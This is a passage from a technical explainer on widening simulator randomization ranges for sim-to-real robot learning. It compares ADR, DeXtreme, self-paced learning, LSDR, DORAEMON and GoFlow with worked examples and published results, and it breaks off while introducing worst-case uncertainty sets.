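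Nobody has to average hundreds of episodes before acting, and the easier levels stay populated, so the policy keeps practising them. How the robots spread out follows from a simple balance. Write $n_k$ for the number of robots at level $k$, $a_k$ for the fraction of them that move up after an episode and $b_k$ for the fraction that move down. If the policy has stopped changing, the spread settles when the traffic between neighbouring levels is equal in both directions:

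$$n_k a_k=n_{k+1}b_{k+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{n_{k+1}}{n_k}=\frac{a_k}{b_{k+1}}.$$

If 60% of the robots at level 3 move up and 30% of those at level 4 move down, level 4 ends up with twice as many robots as level 3. If instead 10% move up and 80% move down, level 4 ends up with an eighth as many.

Demotion prevents the whole population from getting stuck at an impossible level, but by the same formula, many robots can still be there at any time. Suppose level 5 is impossible, so every robot there moves down, and 60% of the robots at level 4 move up. Level 5 then permanently holds 60% as many robots as level 4, and none of them can succeed.

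Distance is also an imperfect measure of skill. A robot can move up a level by sliding down a slippery slope, and one commanded to stand still can't move up unless the rule makes an exception. Using a single level to set several parameters also links their difficulty. If each level raises both motor delay and roughness, a robot that can't cope with the delay also loses practice on rough ground.

### Automatic domain randomization, line by line

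In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which gives each simulator parameter its own pair of limits and lets each limit move separately. The paper's simpler test task is to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand to within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of a target orientation, after which a new target appears. The episode ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or has reached 50 targets, and the policy's score is the number of targets reached.

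Call the simulator parameters $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and let $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ be the current lower and upper limits of $\lambda_i$. The algorithm then runs as follows, with the values that Akkaya and colleagues used for policies:

1. Set both limits of every parameter to its calibrated value, which comes from measurements on the real robot. All ranges have zero width, so training starts in one simulator.
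2. Before each episode, decide by a fair coin toss whether it will be a test. If it isn't, draw every parameter uniformly from its range and train as usual.
3. For a test, pick one parameter at random, pick its lower or upper limit with equal probability, and pin the parameter there. Draw all the others from their ranges.
4. Run the episode and store the score in a buffer that belongs to that limit alone.
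5. When the buffer holds $m=240$ scores, compute their mean and empty the buffer.
6. If the mean is at least $t_H=20$, move the limit outwards by $\Delta=0.02$. If it is at most $t_L=10$, move it inwards by 0.02. Otherwise leave it where it is.
7. Continue until training ends. No limit may go beyond 4.0.

The test episodes also serve as training data. Half of all episodes have one parameter at a limit, so the policy trains at the edges of the ranges more often than it would under uniform sampling. The entropy given in the results is for the uniform distribution, which isn't quite the one the policy trains on.

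A step of 0.02 means different things for different parameters because $\lambda$ is usually not in physical units. In the Rubik's cube task, for example, the conversion for the cube's sliding friction $x$ is

$$x=x_0e^{\lambda},$$

where $x_0$ is the default friction, so one outward step multiplies the upper limit by about 1.02. The cube's size uses $x_0e^{0.15\lambda}$, and the same step changes it by only 0.3%. For some other parameters, such as sensor noise, $\lambda$ controls how widely the noise scatters. Choosing these conversions is a way of deciding by hand how quickly each range can grow.

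Here are three consecutive updates of the upper friction limit, with invented scores. The limit starts at 0.40, 1.49 times the default friction.

| Update | Mean of 240 test episodes | Decision | New limit $\phi^H$ | Highest friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | At least 20: move out | 0.42 | $1.52\,x_0$ |
| 2 | 16.4 | Between 10 and 20: hold | 0.42 | $1.52\,x_0$ |
| 3 | 9.2 | At most 10: move in | 0.40 | $1.49\,x_0$ |

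Friction was the same in the second and third tests, yet the mean fell from 16.4 to 9.2. This can happen without the policy getting worse at handling friction. Other ranges may have widened while the buffer was filling, so that the pinned friction was combined with longer delays or a heavier cube. Because each limit is tested while the other parameters vary over their current ranges, widening one range can cause another to narrow.

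ADR widens a range once the policy averages 20 out of a possible 50 targets at its edge, long before the policy has mastered that edge. The gap between this threshold and the threshold of 10 for narrowing keeps noise in the average from repeatedly moving a limit back and forth. Read literally, the published pseudocode would move an upper limit below the calibrated value at the start of training, because an untrained policy scores close to zero. The actual implementation presumably prevented this.

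ADR can only widen what the simulator contains. To cover other physical effects, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's action with the output of a second network whose weights they drew at random for each episode:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}.$$

ADR also widens the range of the mixing weight $\alpha$. Random networks led to better transfer between simulations than opponents trained to make the policy fail, perhaps because they disturb the policy in more varied ways.

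### What happened on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on the robot for the block task. "Manual" is a policy trained on fixed ranges that the same team had tuned by hand for an earlier project. The simulated scores come from 500 trials on those ranges.

| Policy | Training time | Entropy (nats per dimension) | Mean score, simulated | Mean score, real ± standard error | Median, real |
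|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.8 days | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | Much longer, larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | Much longer, larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

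An entropy of −0.881 means a typical width of 0.41. For a parameter that follows the formula $x=x_0e^{\lambda}$, the highest value would then be 1.5 times the lowest. An entropy of 0.393 means a typical width of 1.48, and the highest value would be 4.4 times the lowest.

Entropy, training time and scale all rise together from row to row, so the table doesn't show how much wider ranges improve transfer by themselves. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run at different times, and the large policy had trained more than twenty times as long as the small one. The XL and XXL policies trained for longer still, on more hardware. Isolating the effect of range width would require training policies for equally long on ranges of different widths and running them all on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues did train on fixed ranges of different widths, but they tested those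 policies only in simulation.

The comparison between the manual policy and the large ADR policy is much better controlled. The two had the same training time, network, settings and computing power (a quarter of the team's usual scale), and differed only in the training distribution. The ADR policy's mean score was 10.6 higher, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Six of its ten trials matched or beat the best manual trial, which reached 11 targets. It also took 4.5 seconds per target, against 32 for the manual policy. This is the best evidence in the table that ADR's ranges improve transfer, though it isn't proof, because it compares only one trained policy of each kind.

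In simulation the manual policy was slightly ahead of the large ADR policy, at 42.5 against 40.5. The simulated test used the ranges on which the manual policy had trained, which flattered it. Those ranges had once worked on the real robot, too. The earlier project's policy had averaged 18.8 targets, but when the team ran it again after changing the hand and the simulator, it managed only 4.0. Hand-tuned ranges evidently go out of date when the hardware changes. (The manual policy's entropy in the table needs a caveat as well. It comes from running ADR with the policy frozen until the limits stopped moving, so it describes how much variation the policy could tolerate and not how much it had trained on.)

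### The Rubik's cube

The harder task was to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with one hand. Standard software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. For the quantitative test, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is equally difficult and carries less risk of human error. The scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube.

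| Policy | Entropy | Mean steps completed ± standard error | At least half the scramble | Whole scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, about 2 weeks | −0.569 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about 2 weeks | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL, cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 20% | 0% |

Each row again summarizes ten trials. In every row but the last, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. The best policy completed the whole scramble in two of its ten trials, and only with these sensors. The test was close to the worst case, though, because almost every real solution needs fewer than 26 quarter turns.

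With equal training, ADR raised the mean from 1.8 to 3.8 steps, and neither policy came close to halfway. The much larger gain came with months of further training, during which Akkaya and colleagues also improved the simulator, changed ADR and enlarged the network, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The last two ADR versions have almost the same entropy, but their means differ by nine steps. The standard error of that difference is about 6.5, so it may be noise, or training may have helped in a way that entropy doesn't measure.

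A more accurate simulator also helped. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, policies from the old simulator averaged 4.8 turns on the real hand. Policies trained after the team recalibrated the simulated hand and improved its tendon model averaged 14.3. Careful calibration was still necessary with ADR, which widens each range outwards from the calibrated setting.

ADR also works for training a network that estimates an object's position from images. The measure of performance is then the share of sufficiently accurate estimates instead of the number of successes, with thresholds of 70% and 30%. The gains were small. On real images of the block, the average position error was 8.5 mm with manual ranges and 7.9 mm with ADR.

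### Thousands of tests at once

At full scale, the block task used 32 graphics processors and 400 machines with 32 processor cores each. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) needed only eight graphics processors and two and a half days. Its simulator ran 16,384 hands in parallel on each graphics processor, with 40% of the hands running ADR tests at any time. The robot was also simpler, a four-fingered hand with a fixed wrist, and used three ordinary cameras to locate the cube.

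Vectorised ADR keeps the principle but changes several details. A limit needs 256 scores before it can move. It moves out when their mean is above 20 and in when the mean is below 5, so the policy has to do much worse than in the 2019 version before a range shrinks. When a limit does not move, its scores stay in the queue and new ones replace the oldest, whereas the 2019 version emptied its buffer. The newer version can therefore react sooner, but it also checks the same limit more often, which makes the mean more likely to cross a threshold by chance.

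The step size is different for each parameter. Handa and colleagues accepted the extra tuning in return for more stable training and for doing without some of the conversions between $\lambda$ and physical units. Training also starts from modest ranges instead of a single point, and preset bounds can stop a limit from going too far. These are some of the ranges at the start and at the end:

| Parameter | Initial range | Range found by ADR |
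|---|---|---|
| Friction of the hand (multiple of default) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Friction of the cube (multiple of default) | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Motor effort (multiple of default) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 2.49 |
| Chance that an action arrives late | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Chance that a cube position arrives late | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.47 |
| Weight $\alpha$ of the random network | 0 | 0 to 0.16 |
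| Mass of the cube (multiple of default) | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The cube's mass didn't change because the software couldn't alter it during a run. The motor-effort range grew only upwards, perhaps because weak motors were too hard for the policy or because a preset bound held the lower limit. The policy may not handle all the conditions in the right-hand column well, because a limit moves out after a mean above 20 at its previous position and can stay at the new one as long as the mean doesn't fall below 5.

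Handa and colleagues tested their ADR policy and a policy with manually tuned ranges on the real hand, each in three sets of ten trials on different days. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes per trial, and the manual policy averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. The longest ADR run reached 112 targets and the longest manual run reached 35. The manual policy sometimes got stuck with the cube in one position, while the ADR policy could usually free itself. It also tended to close its fingers around the cube, hiding it from the cameras.

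ADR roughly doubled the average on a second robot with a second simulator, which is useful confirmation. But the ADR policy also trained for longer (60 hours against about 34). The researchers also noticed that policies with identical randomization but different random seeds could behave very differently on the robot, so comparing two individual policies can't rule out that one did better by chance.

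The final entropy was about −0.2, which isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures because the two teams used different parameters and scales. It is lower than the figure for OpenAI's medium policy, yet this policy did far better on its hand than the medium policy did on OpenAI's. Handa and colleagues treat entropy as a rough proxy for the amount of randomization rather than a measure of difficulty.

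### ADR as a yardstick in 2026

Researchers still use the DeXtreme task with ADR. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues used it to test EigenDEXplore, a new exploration method. A policy normally explores by adding independent random noise to each joint, which rarely produces coordinated movement of several fingers. EigenDEXplore adds a second source of noise that moves the joints together in patterns extracted from recordings of human hands, without changing the actions available to the policy.

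After two billion simulated frames, policies trained in this way averaged 12.3 successes over five random seeds, compared with 8.8 for ordinary noise. On a real hand the means were 11.9 and 8.45, from 40 trials with one policy of each kind. Both groups trained with ADR, so the difference reflects the noise and doesn't show whether ADR itself helps. The ranges widened earlier with the better exploration, although the widening rule was the same. An ADR entropy curve therefore largely reflects how fast the policy learns, and anything that speeds up learning will raise it.

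Testing each policy on its own final ranges also makes comparisons unfair, because the policy that has progressed further is tested under harder conditions. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by testing every policy at the same level of randomization, −0.5 nats per dimension.

### What independent limits cost

Each ADR test evaluates only one limit. With 20 parameters there are 40 limits, and moving each once takes $40\times 240=9{,}600$ test episodes in the 2019 version. Widening one parameter's range from zero to 1.13, the typical width for the large block policy, takes at least 57 successful tests, or nearly 13,700 episodes, and more if the range narrows along the way. The total number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of parameters, including those that hardly affect the task.

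Parallel simulation keeps the wait for these tests manageable. In DeXtreme, one graphics processor runs tests on about 6,550 simulated hands at any moment. Spread over 40 limits, that makes 164 hands per limit, so a queue of 256 results fills up after each hand completes one or two episodes. A team that can simulate only a few dozen robots at a time would wait far longer.

A more basic limitation is that ADR treats the parameters as independent. Its training range is always a box, in which any friction between two limits can occur with any delay between two others. The settings that a policy can handle may not form a box, because the policy may manage low friction or long delay alone but not both together.

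Averaging hides such a corner. Suppose a policy scores 30 at the upper delay limit, except on the slipperiest fraction $s$ of the friction range, where it always scores zero. The mean for that delay limit is then

$$30\,(1-s).$$

With the 2019 thresholds, ADR keeps raising the delay limit until $s$ reaches one third, and reduces it only once $s$ reaches two thirds. Between those values the limit stays where it is, and the policy keeps training in a box with a large corner where it scores zero. If the lower threshold is 5 instead of 10, ADR reduces the limit only when $s$ is above five sixths. The tests include combinations from that corner, but ADR averages their zeros with good scores from elsewhere in the range and never checks which combinations failed.

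The result can also depend on the order in which the limits move. If delay widens first, the policy learns to cope with delay, but every later friction test includes long delays and is harder to pass. The reverse happens if friction widens first. Handa and colleagues report, from practical experience and not a controlled experiment, that ADR can favour one parameter at the expense of another in this way. As a partial remedy, they ran a separate copy of ADR on each of the eight graphics processors. The copies can widen their ranges in different orders, so one policy trains on up to eight different boxes, though each may still have its own dead corner.

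## Widening a whole distribution while keeping a set success rate

ADR moves one limit at a time. Another approach describes the whole training distribution with a few numbers and adjusts them together, using every training episode. It grew out of curriculum learning for cases where the designer already knows the final tasks the policy must master.

### Moving towards a known target

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take a target distribution $\mu(\xi)$ as given and let the training distribution $p(\xi)$ differ from it at first. They maximize

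$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]-\eta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(\xi)}{\mu(\xi)}\right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the distributions $p$ and $\mu$ match and grows as $p$ puts more probability where $\mu$ has little. The weight $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty for a mismatch.

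For a fixed policy, and a distribution free to take any shape, the best choice is

$$p(\xi)\propto\mu(\xi)\,e^{J(\pi,\xi)/\eta}.$$

Suppose two tasks are equally likely under the target distribution, and the policy scores 10 on one and 2 on the other. With $\eta=4$, it trains on the first task 7.4 times as often as on the second. With $\eta=40$, the ratio is only 1.2. Raising $\eta$ therefore shifts training from the tasks the policy already does well toward the distribution the designer wants.

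In practice $p$ is a Gaussian, and training alternates between improving the policy on the current $p$ and adjusting its mean and covariance. After an initial phase with no penalty, Klink and colleagues set $\eta$ so that the penalty is a fixed fraction of the average return. As $p$ approaches the target, the divergence shrinks, so $\eta$ rises to maintain that fraction, which moves $p$ the rest of the way to the target.

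Each update also caps the divergence between the new $p$ and the previous one. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) explains that the adjustment relies on a value network to predict each task's return, and that those predictions may be badly wrong for tasks the current $p$ rarely samples. Without the cap, $p$ could jump to tasks whose returns the network overestimates.

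In one experiment, the agent had to slide a point mass through a gate in a wall. The gate's width and position and the ground's friction varied, but the target was essentially a single task with a narrow gate in one place and no friction. Over 20 runs with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, self-paced training reached a mean return of 9.35, compared with 2.46 for training directly on the target, 2.34 for ALP-GMM (the learning-progress method), and 0.53 for training on random tasks.

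Self-paced training had a smaller advantage when the target distribution was broad. When a robot arm had to catch balls thrown to many different places, self-paced training scored 53.9 with PPO, against 46.5 for ALP-GMM. With another learning algorithm, it scored 47.0, against 45.8 for the best competing curriculum. Training for robustness resembles ball catching more than the point-mass task with its single narrow gate, so self-paced training will probably help less there than the point-mass result suggests.

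### Starting from a reference range

Self-paced learning needs to know where it is going, but nobody knows the exact friction and damping of the real robot. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, replace the target with a deliberately excessive reference range, which includes settings where the task is impossible. Their method, LSDR, looks for the part of this range on which it is worth training. With $u$ for the reference distribution and $p_\phi$ for the training distribution with adjustable numbers $\phi$, it maximizes

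$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim u}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\log p_\phi(\xi)\right]-\eta\,D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p_\phi).$$

The first term moves probability towards settings with high returns. The second has its arguments in the opposite order from the self-paced penalty, so it punishes $p_\phi$ for leaving any part of the reference range uncovered. Since $u$ is fixed, the two terms combine into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim u}\left[\left(J(\pi,\xi)+\eta\right)\log p_\phi(\xi)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

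LSDR thus fits $p_\phi$ to settings drawn from the reference range, each weighted by its return plus $\eta$.

Mozifian and colleagues first varied one parameter at a time, starting with $p_\phi$ as wide as the reference range, so the distribution had to shrink. For the size of the simulated hopper's torso, the reference range ran from −0.1 to 0.2, and the method settled on roughly 0.002 to 0.09, close to the sizes at which ordinary training from scratch works. Seven repetitions gave nearly the same limits. But the learned friction range ran from −3 to 3, and negative friction isn't physically possible. LSDR finds settings where the simulated robot earns reward, even if a real robot could not encounter them.

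Across the full reference range, the resulting policies did better than policies trained on that whole range from the start, both before and after fine-tuning on the test settings. But they received the simulator parameters as input, so the experiment doesn't show that they could run on a robot whose parameters are unknown.

The method also needs extra episodes because it runs the policy across the whole reference range, including settings where the task is impossible. When Mozifian and colleagues tried to avoid these episodes by using samples from $p_\phi$ itself, the one-parameter distributions collapsed. Once a setting had become rare, the method got no more information about it, and nothing made it more likely again.

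With several parameters, $p_\phi$ is a bell curve that starts narrow, and its shape limits how broad it can usefully become. If $\eta$ is so large that the weights are nearly equal, the best-fitting bell curve for a flat range of half-width $W$ has a standard deviation of $W/\sqrt{3}$ and samples the ends of the range only about a fifth as densely as the middle. Tiboni and colleagues say LSDR stopped at intermediate entropies in their tests because of this kind of fitting.

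### Breadth as the goal

If the target is uniform over a region of volume $V$, the self-paced penalty simplifies to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)=\log V-H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is now the total entropy rather than the average per dimension. Moving towards a uniform target is therefore the same as increasing entropy, and entropy can be defined without any target. Tiboni and colleagues build their method, DORAEMON (Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization), on this:

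$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ H(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\pi,\phi)\ge\alpha.$$

$G$ is the policy's success rate over settings drawn from $p_\phi$, and $\alpha$ is the lowest rate the designer will accept. Return only has to be high enough to count as success, not as high as possible, so training can widen $p_\phi$ whenever $G$ is above $\alpha$.

A robust policy must also retain more skills than one trained with a self-paced curriculum. It must still work on slippery tables while it learns to handle rough ones, because the real table could be either. In self-paced training, a policy that can pass through the narrow gate no longer needs to be able to pass through a wide one.

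DORAEMON gives each parameter its own Beta distribution. With the parameter's allowed range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the density is

$$p(x)\propto x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}.$$

The beta distribution is flat when $a=b=1$. Large equal values produce a narrow peak in the middle, and unequal values shift the peak to one side. In the simulated benchmarks, every parameter starts at $a=b=100$, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5% of the range. For example, the hopper's friction can vary from 0.17 to 2.93, and about 95% of draws from the starting distribution lie within 0.2 of the midpoint, 1.55.

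A Beta distribution needs outer bounds, so the designer still has to choose the widest range worth considering. DORAEMON behaved similarly in most tests with Gaussian distributions, which don't need bounds. Unlike LSDR, DORAEMON doesn't have to run the policy across the whole range to adjust the distribution.

### One update, step by step

Write $\kappa$ for the largest KL divergence that the method allows between the new distribution and the old one. (Tiboni and colleagues call it $\epsilon$.) One round of training then goes as follows:

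1. Draw $K$ settings from the current distribution, run one episode in each, and record which ones succeed.
2. Train the policy on these episodes with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Compute the success rate. If it is at least $\alpha$, go to step 5.
4. If it is below $\alpha$, search within the allowed divergence for the distribution with the highest estimated success rate. If even that one falls short, adopt it and start the next round. If it reaches $\alpha$, continue from there.
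5. Among the distributions within reach whose estimated success rate is at least $\alpha$, adopt the one with the highest entropy.

Steps 4 and 5 need the success rate under distributions that the policy hasn't trained on yet. DORAEMON estimates it by *importance sampling*, which reweights episodes from one distribution to stand for another:

$$\hat G(\phi')=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{\phi'}(\xi_k)}{p_\phi(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k,$$

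where $\sigma_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. An episode counts for more if its setting would be more common under the proposed distribution $p_{\phi'}$.

Take an invented case with two levels of friction. Out of 100 episodes, 80 have low friction and 72 of those succeed, while 20 have high friction and 8 of those succeed. The current success rate is 80%. A proposed distribution would draw low friction 60% of the time and high friction 40% of the time, so the low-friction episodes get a weight of 0.75 and the high-friction ones a weight of 2. The estimate is

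$$\frac{72\times0.75+8\times2}{100}=70\%,$$

and it didn't require a single new episode.

The estimate is vulnerable to chance because it relies most on the settings with the fewest episodes. If 12 of the 20 high-friction episodes had happened to succeed, the estimate would have been 78%, and with $\alpha=0.75$ the method would have wrongly accepted the distribution. For any one proposal, these chance errors average out. But the search compares many proposals and tends to pick those whose success rates are overestimated by chance, so the chosen distribution is often harder than its estimate suggests. The episodes also predate the latest policy update, which may have made the policy worse at some settings.

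The cap $\kappa$ limits the damage by keeping the weights moderate. The proposal above diverges from the current distribution by about 0.10. With a cap of 0.05, one of the values Tiboni and colleagues tried, the share of high-friction episodes could rise only from 20% to about 33% in one update.

Step 4 is the back-up for updates that widen the distribution too far. Self-paced methods keep training when performance falls short, on the assumption that the policy will catch up. That assumption is riskier when some of the new settings may be impossible. In ablation tests, the back-up step kept the success rate close to $\alpha$ as the distribution grew.

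### The cart on the slope again

Suppose the cart that pushes against gravity can hold itself on slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the policy has learned to do so on every feasible slope. If the training angles are uniform between $-W$ and $W$ degrees, with $W$ at least 30, the success rate is

$$G=\frac{30}{W}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the range can widen until $W=60$, when half of all training episodes are on slopes that no policy could manage. With $\alpha=0.75$ it stops at 40, and with $\alpha=0.9$ at about 33. The choice of $\alpha$ sets how far past the 30-degree limit the range may go, but doesn't identify the limit itself.

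A low $\alpha$ lets the policy practise on more unsolved settings during training. A policy that can so far handle slopes of 10 degrees may train on slopes of up to 20 degrees if $\alpha=0.5$, but only up to about 11 if $\alpha=0.9$. The stricter value slows progress at the beginning but wastes fewer episodes at the end.

The flat range simplifies the version that Tiboni and colleagues ran, in which the angle follows a Beta distribution between −90 and 90 degrees. This distribution can concentrate on gentle slopes while keeping a little probability on very steep ones. With a 30-degree limit and $a=b=2$, for example, the cart would succeed in 48% of episodes, compared with 33% for a flat distribution over the same range. The policies they trained with different values of $\alpha$ all learned to balance the cart on the full range of feasible slopes.

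The same calculation shows why entropy is a poor guide near its maximum. Moving from the flat distribution to $a=b=2$ lowers the entropy by only 0.125 nats, even though the steepest slopes almost disappear from training.

### Setting $\alpha$ and the meaning of success

Tiboni and colleagues compared $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on the simulated hopper, with seven parameters varying. The policy trained with 0.5 succeeded most widely across the full range, probably because the lower value allowed a broader training distribution. They used 0.5 in all their other experiments.

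If success means reaching a certain return, the constraint at $\alpha=0.5$ requires the median return to be at least that high. The median suits this constraint better than the mean because a disastrous return in an impossible setting counts as one failure, however bad it is. ADR's rule uses the mean score at a limit, which a few terrible episodes can drag down when scores have no lower bound.

The designer must define success. For the hopper, Tiboni and colleagues tried return thresholds of 1400, 1600 (their usual choice) and 1800, with the required success rate $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. DORAEMON kept the median return near or above each threshold, sacrificing return to broaden the distribution as far as the threshold allowed. Across the simulated tasks, they aimed for thresholds of roughly 80% of the return that a policy trained without randomization earns at the nominal setting. A 50% success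 rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, because lowering the threshold makes the same behaviour count as more successful.

### Pushing the box

The most demanding test was the box-pushing task with 17 parameters. Each method produced ten policies. In simulation, each policy ran 1,000 episodes over the full ranges. On the real arm, each policy ran once in three set-ups with different centres of mass for the box and different table friction, for a total of 30 episodes per method.

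| Method | Success, simulated | Success, real | Mean final distance from goal, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| No randomization | 15.06% | 13.33% | 8.1 cm |
| ADR | 30.45% | 26.67% | 4.2 cm |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 46.67% | 7.4 cm |
| DORAEMON | **66.57%** | **60%** | **2.7 cm** |

On the real arm, DORAEMON leads ADR by 33 percentage points, which is close to three standard errors. It leads LSDR by 13 points, or four more successes out of 30, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. These standard errors treat the episodes as independent, but each policy ran three of them, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The lead over LSDR is much clearer in simulation. ADR's success rate understates its performance, since its boxes typically stopped just outside the 3 cm circle, while LSDR's failures were often large misses.

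How DORAEMON compares with ADR probably depends on the amount of data. Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's result to how slowly it widened its ranges, which were still too narrow when training ended. OpenAI's Rubik's cube project and DeXtreme had far more simulated experience. The box experiment is good evidence that DORAEMON uses episodes more efficiently, but it doesn't show which method would do better with thousands of robots in parallel.

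For every method, they periodically tested the policy over the full parameter ranges during training and kept the best version. The simulated results come from those same ranges, so they aren't a held-out test, but the real episodes played no part in the choice. The experiment therefore relied on a reference range to pick the policy, though not to shape the distribution.

### Success within the distribution, decline outside it

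Picking the best policy was important because performance sometimes declined during training. On two of the simulated benchmarks, the two-legged Walker2D and the Swimmer, DORAEMON's success rate over the full range rose and then fell. The box-pushing policies also got worse as the distribution neared its full width, and the best one came from an intermediate stage. Tiboni and colleagues suspect that very hard or impossible settings destabilized training.

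The back-up step helped keep the success rate at 50%, but Tiboni and colleagues found that adding it did not necessarily improve success over the full range. On the walker, in one set of runs with 13 parameters, the total entropy fell from 9.93 after 5 million steps to 8.46 after 15 million as the method narrowed the distribution to maintain that rate. The rate covers only the current distribution, which can move to an easy region where the policy succeeds often enough but loses the ability to handle earlier settings. The step changes the distribution but not the policy's weights, so it can't restore a lost skill. Restoring an earlier policy is a separate remedy.

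### Regions that aren't centred or box-shaped

Two papers from 2025 re-test DORAEMON. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to laser control and finds that it performs about as well as uniform ranges tuned by hand, so there it saved only tuning work.

The other paper tests a structural weakness in DORAEMON. Its Beta distributions are independent of one another, so, much like ADR's box, they handle combinations of parameters poorly. If a policy fails only when low friction and long delay occur together, the failures do lower DORAEMON's measured success rate. But DORAEMON can make that combination rarer only by sampling low friction or long delay less often overall.

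Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, replace the separate distributions with a *normalizing flow*. This is a neural network that reversibly stretches and bends a simple distribution into a complicated one. If it turns a simple sample $z$ into the setting $\xi=f(z)$, the density is

$$\log p(\xi)=\log p_Z(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|,$$

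so settings become rarer where $f$ stretches the space and more common where it compresses it. The result can have several separate peaks, or leave out one corner of a box. Their method, GoFlow, maximizes the expected return plus a weighted entropy term, minus a penalty for changing the distribution too quickly. It has no equivalent of $\alpha$, so the balance between return and breadth depends on the chosen weights and on the scale of the rewards.

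In one illustrative task, the policy has to guess its own position from a noisy reading that is accurate only near certain points on a plane. The feasible region is therefore a set of separate patches, and the centre of the range may lie outside all of them. GoFlow's distribution came to resemble these patches, while those of the older methods could not. A method that starts at the centre may also start where the task is impossible. If no episode succeeds there, DORAEMON's importance-sampling estimate is zero for every proposed distribution, so its back-up step has no basis for choosing among them.

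Curtis and colleagues then compared the methods on simulated robots and a gear-insertion task, with five random seeds each. They measured *coverage*, the share of 4,096 settings drawn evenly from the full range in which the policy's return exceeds a threshold. GoFlow matched or beat DORAEMON, LSDR and ADR on every task, and its advantage was greatest when the easy settings were off-centre, irregular in shape or dependent on several parameters at once. They chose very wide ranges with low coverage to highlight this advantage, so the results don't show that a flow justifies its extra complexity when the feasible region is roughly a box around the nominal setting. They also report that GoFlow transferred better to a real arm inserting gears.

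Because the flow is so flexible, it can collapse onto a small region. To prevent this, GoFlow runs the policy in every round on settings drawn evenly from the full range. Like LSDR, it therefore needs a reference range and extra episodes, which DORAEMON avoided. The flow is also sometimes unstable in training, so results vary more between runs. A stronger penalty on rapid changes makes it steadier but slows learning.

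Curtis and colleagues also used the learned distribution to judge where the policy can be trusted. In the gear task, the uncertain parameters describe how the gear sits in the robot's gripper, which the robot has to estimate from camera images. A planner compares the remaining uncertainty with the settings that the flow samples often and for which the value network predicts success. In a demonstration, the robot inserted the nearest and largest gear straight away but moved its camera closer to the other two before trying to insert them. It still couldn't tell how far those gears were rotated about their own axes, but it went ahead because the flow had spread evenly over that angle.

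## Widening the worst case: uncertainty budgets and adversary strength

ADR and DORAEMON let good results in some settings make up for failures in others. Worst-case methods prevent this by giving an opponent some control over the dynamics and training the policy against whatever lowers its performance most. The opponent can be a mathematical formula or a second learned policy, and a curriculum gradually increases its power.

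### A ball of possible dynamics

Write $P_0(s'\mid s,a)$ for the nominal dynamics, meaning the probability that the simulator moves to state $s'$ when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *uncertainty set* contains all dynamics within a KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the nominal ones:

$$\mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)=\left\{P:\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } s,a\right\}.$$

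The radius $\varepsilon$ is the *robustness budget*. The *robust return* is the lowest return that any member of the set can produce:

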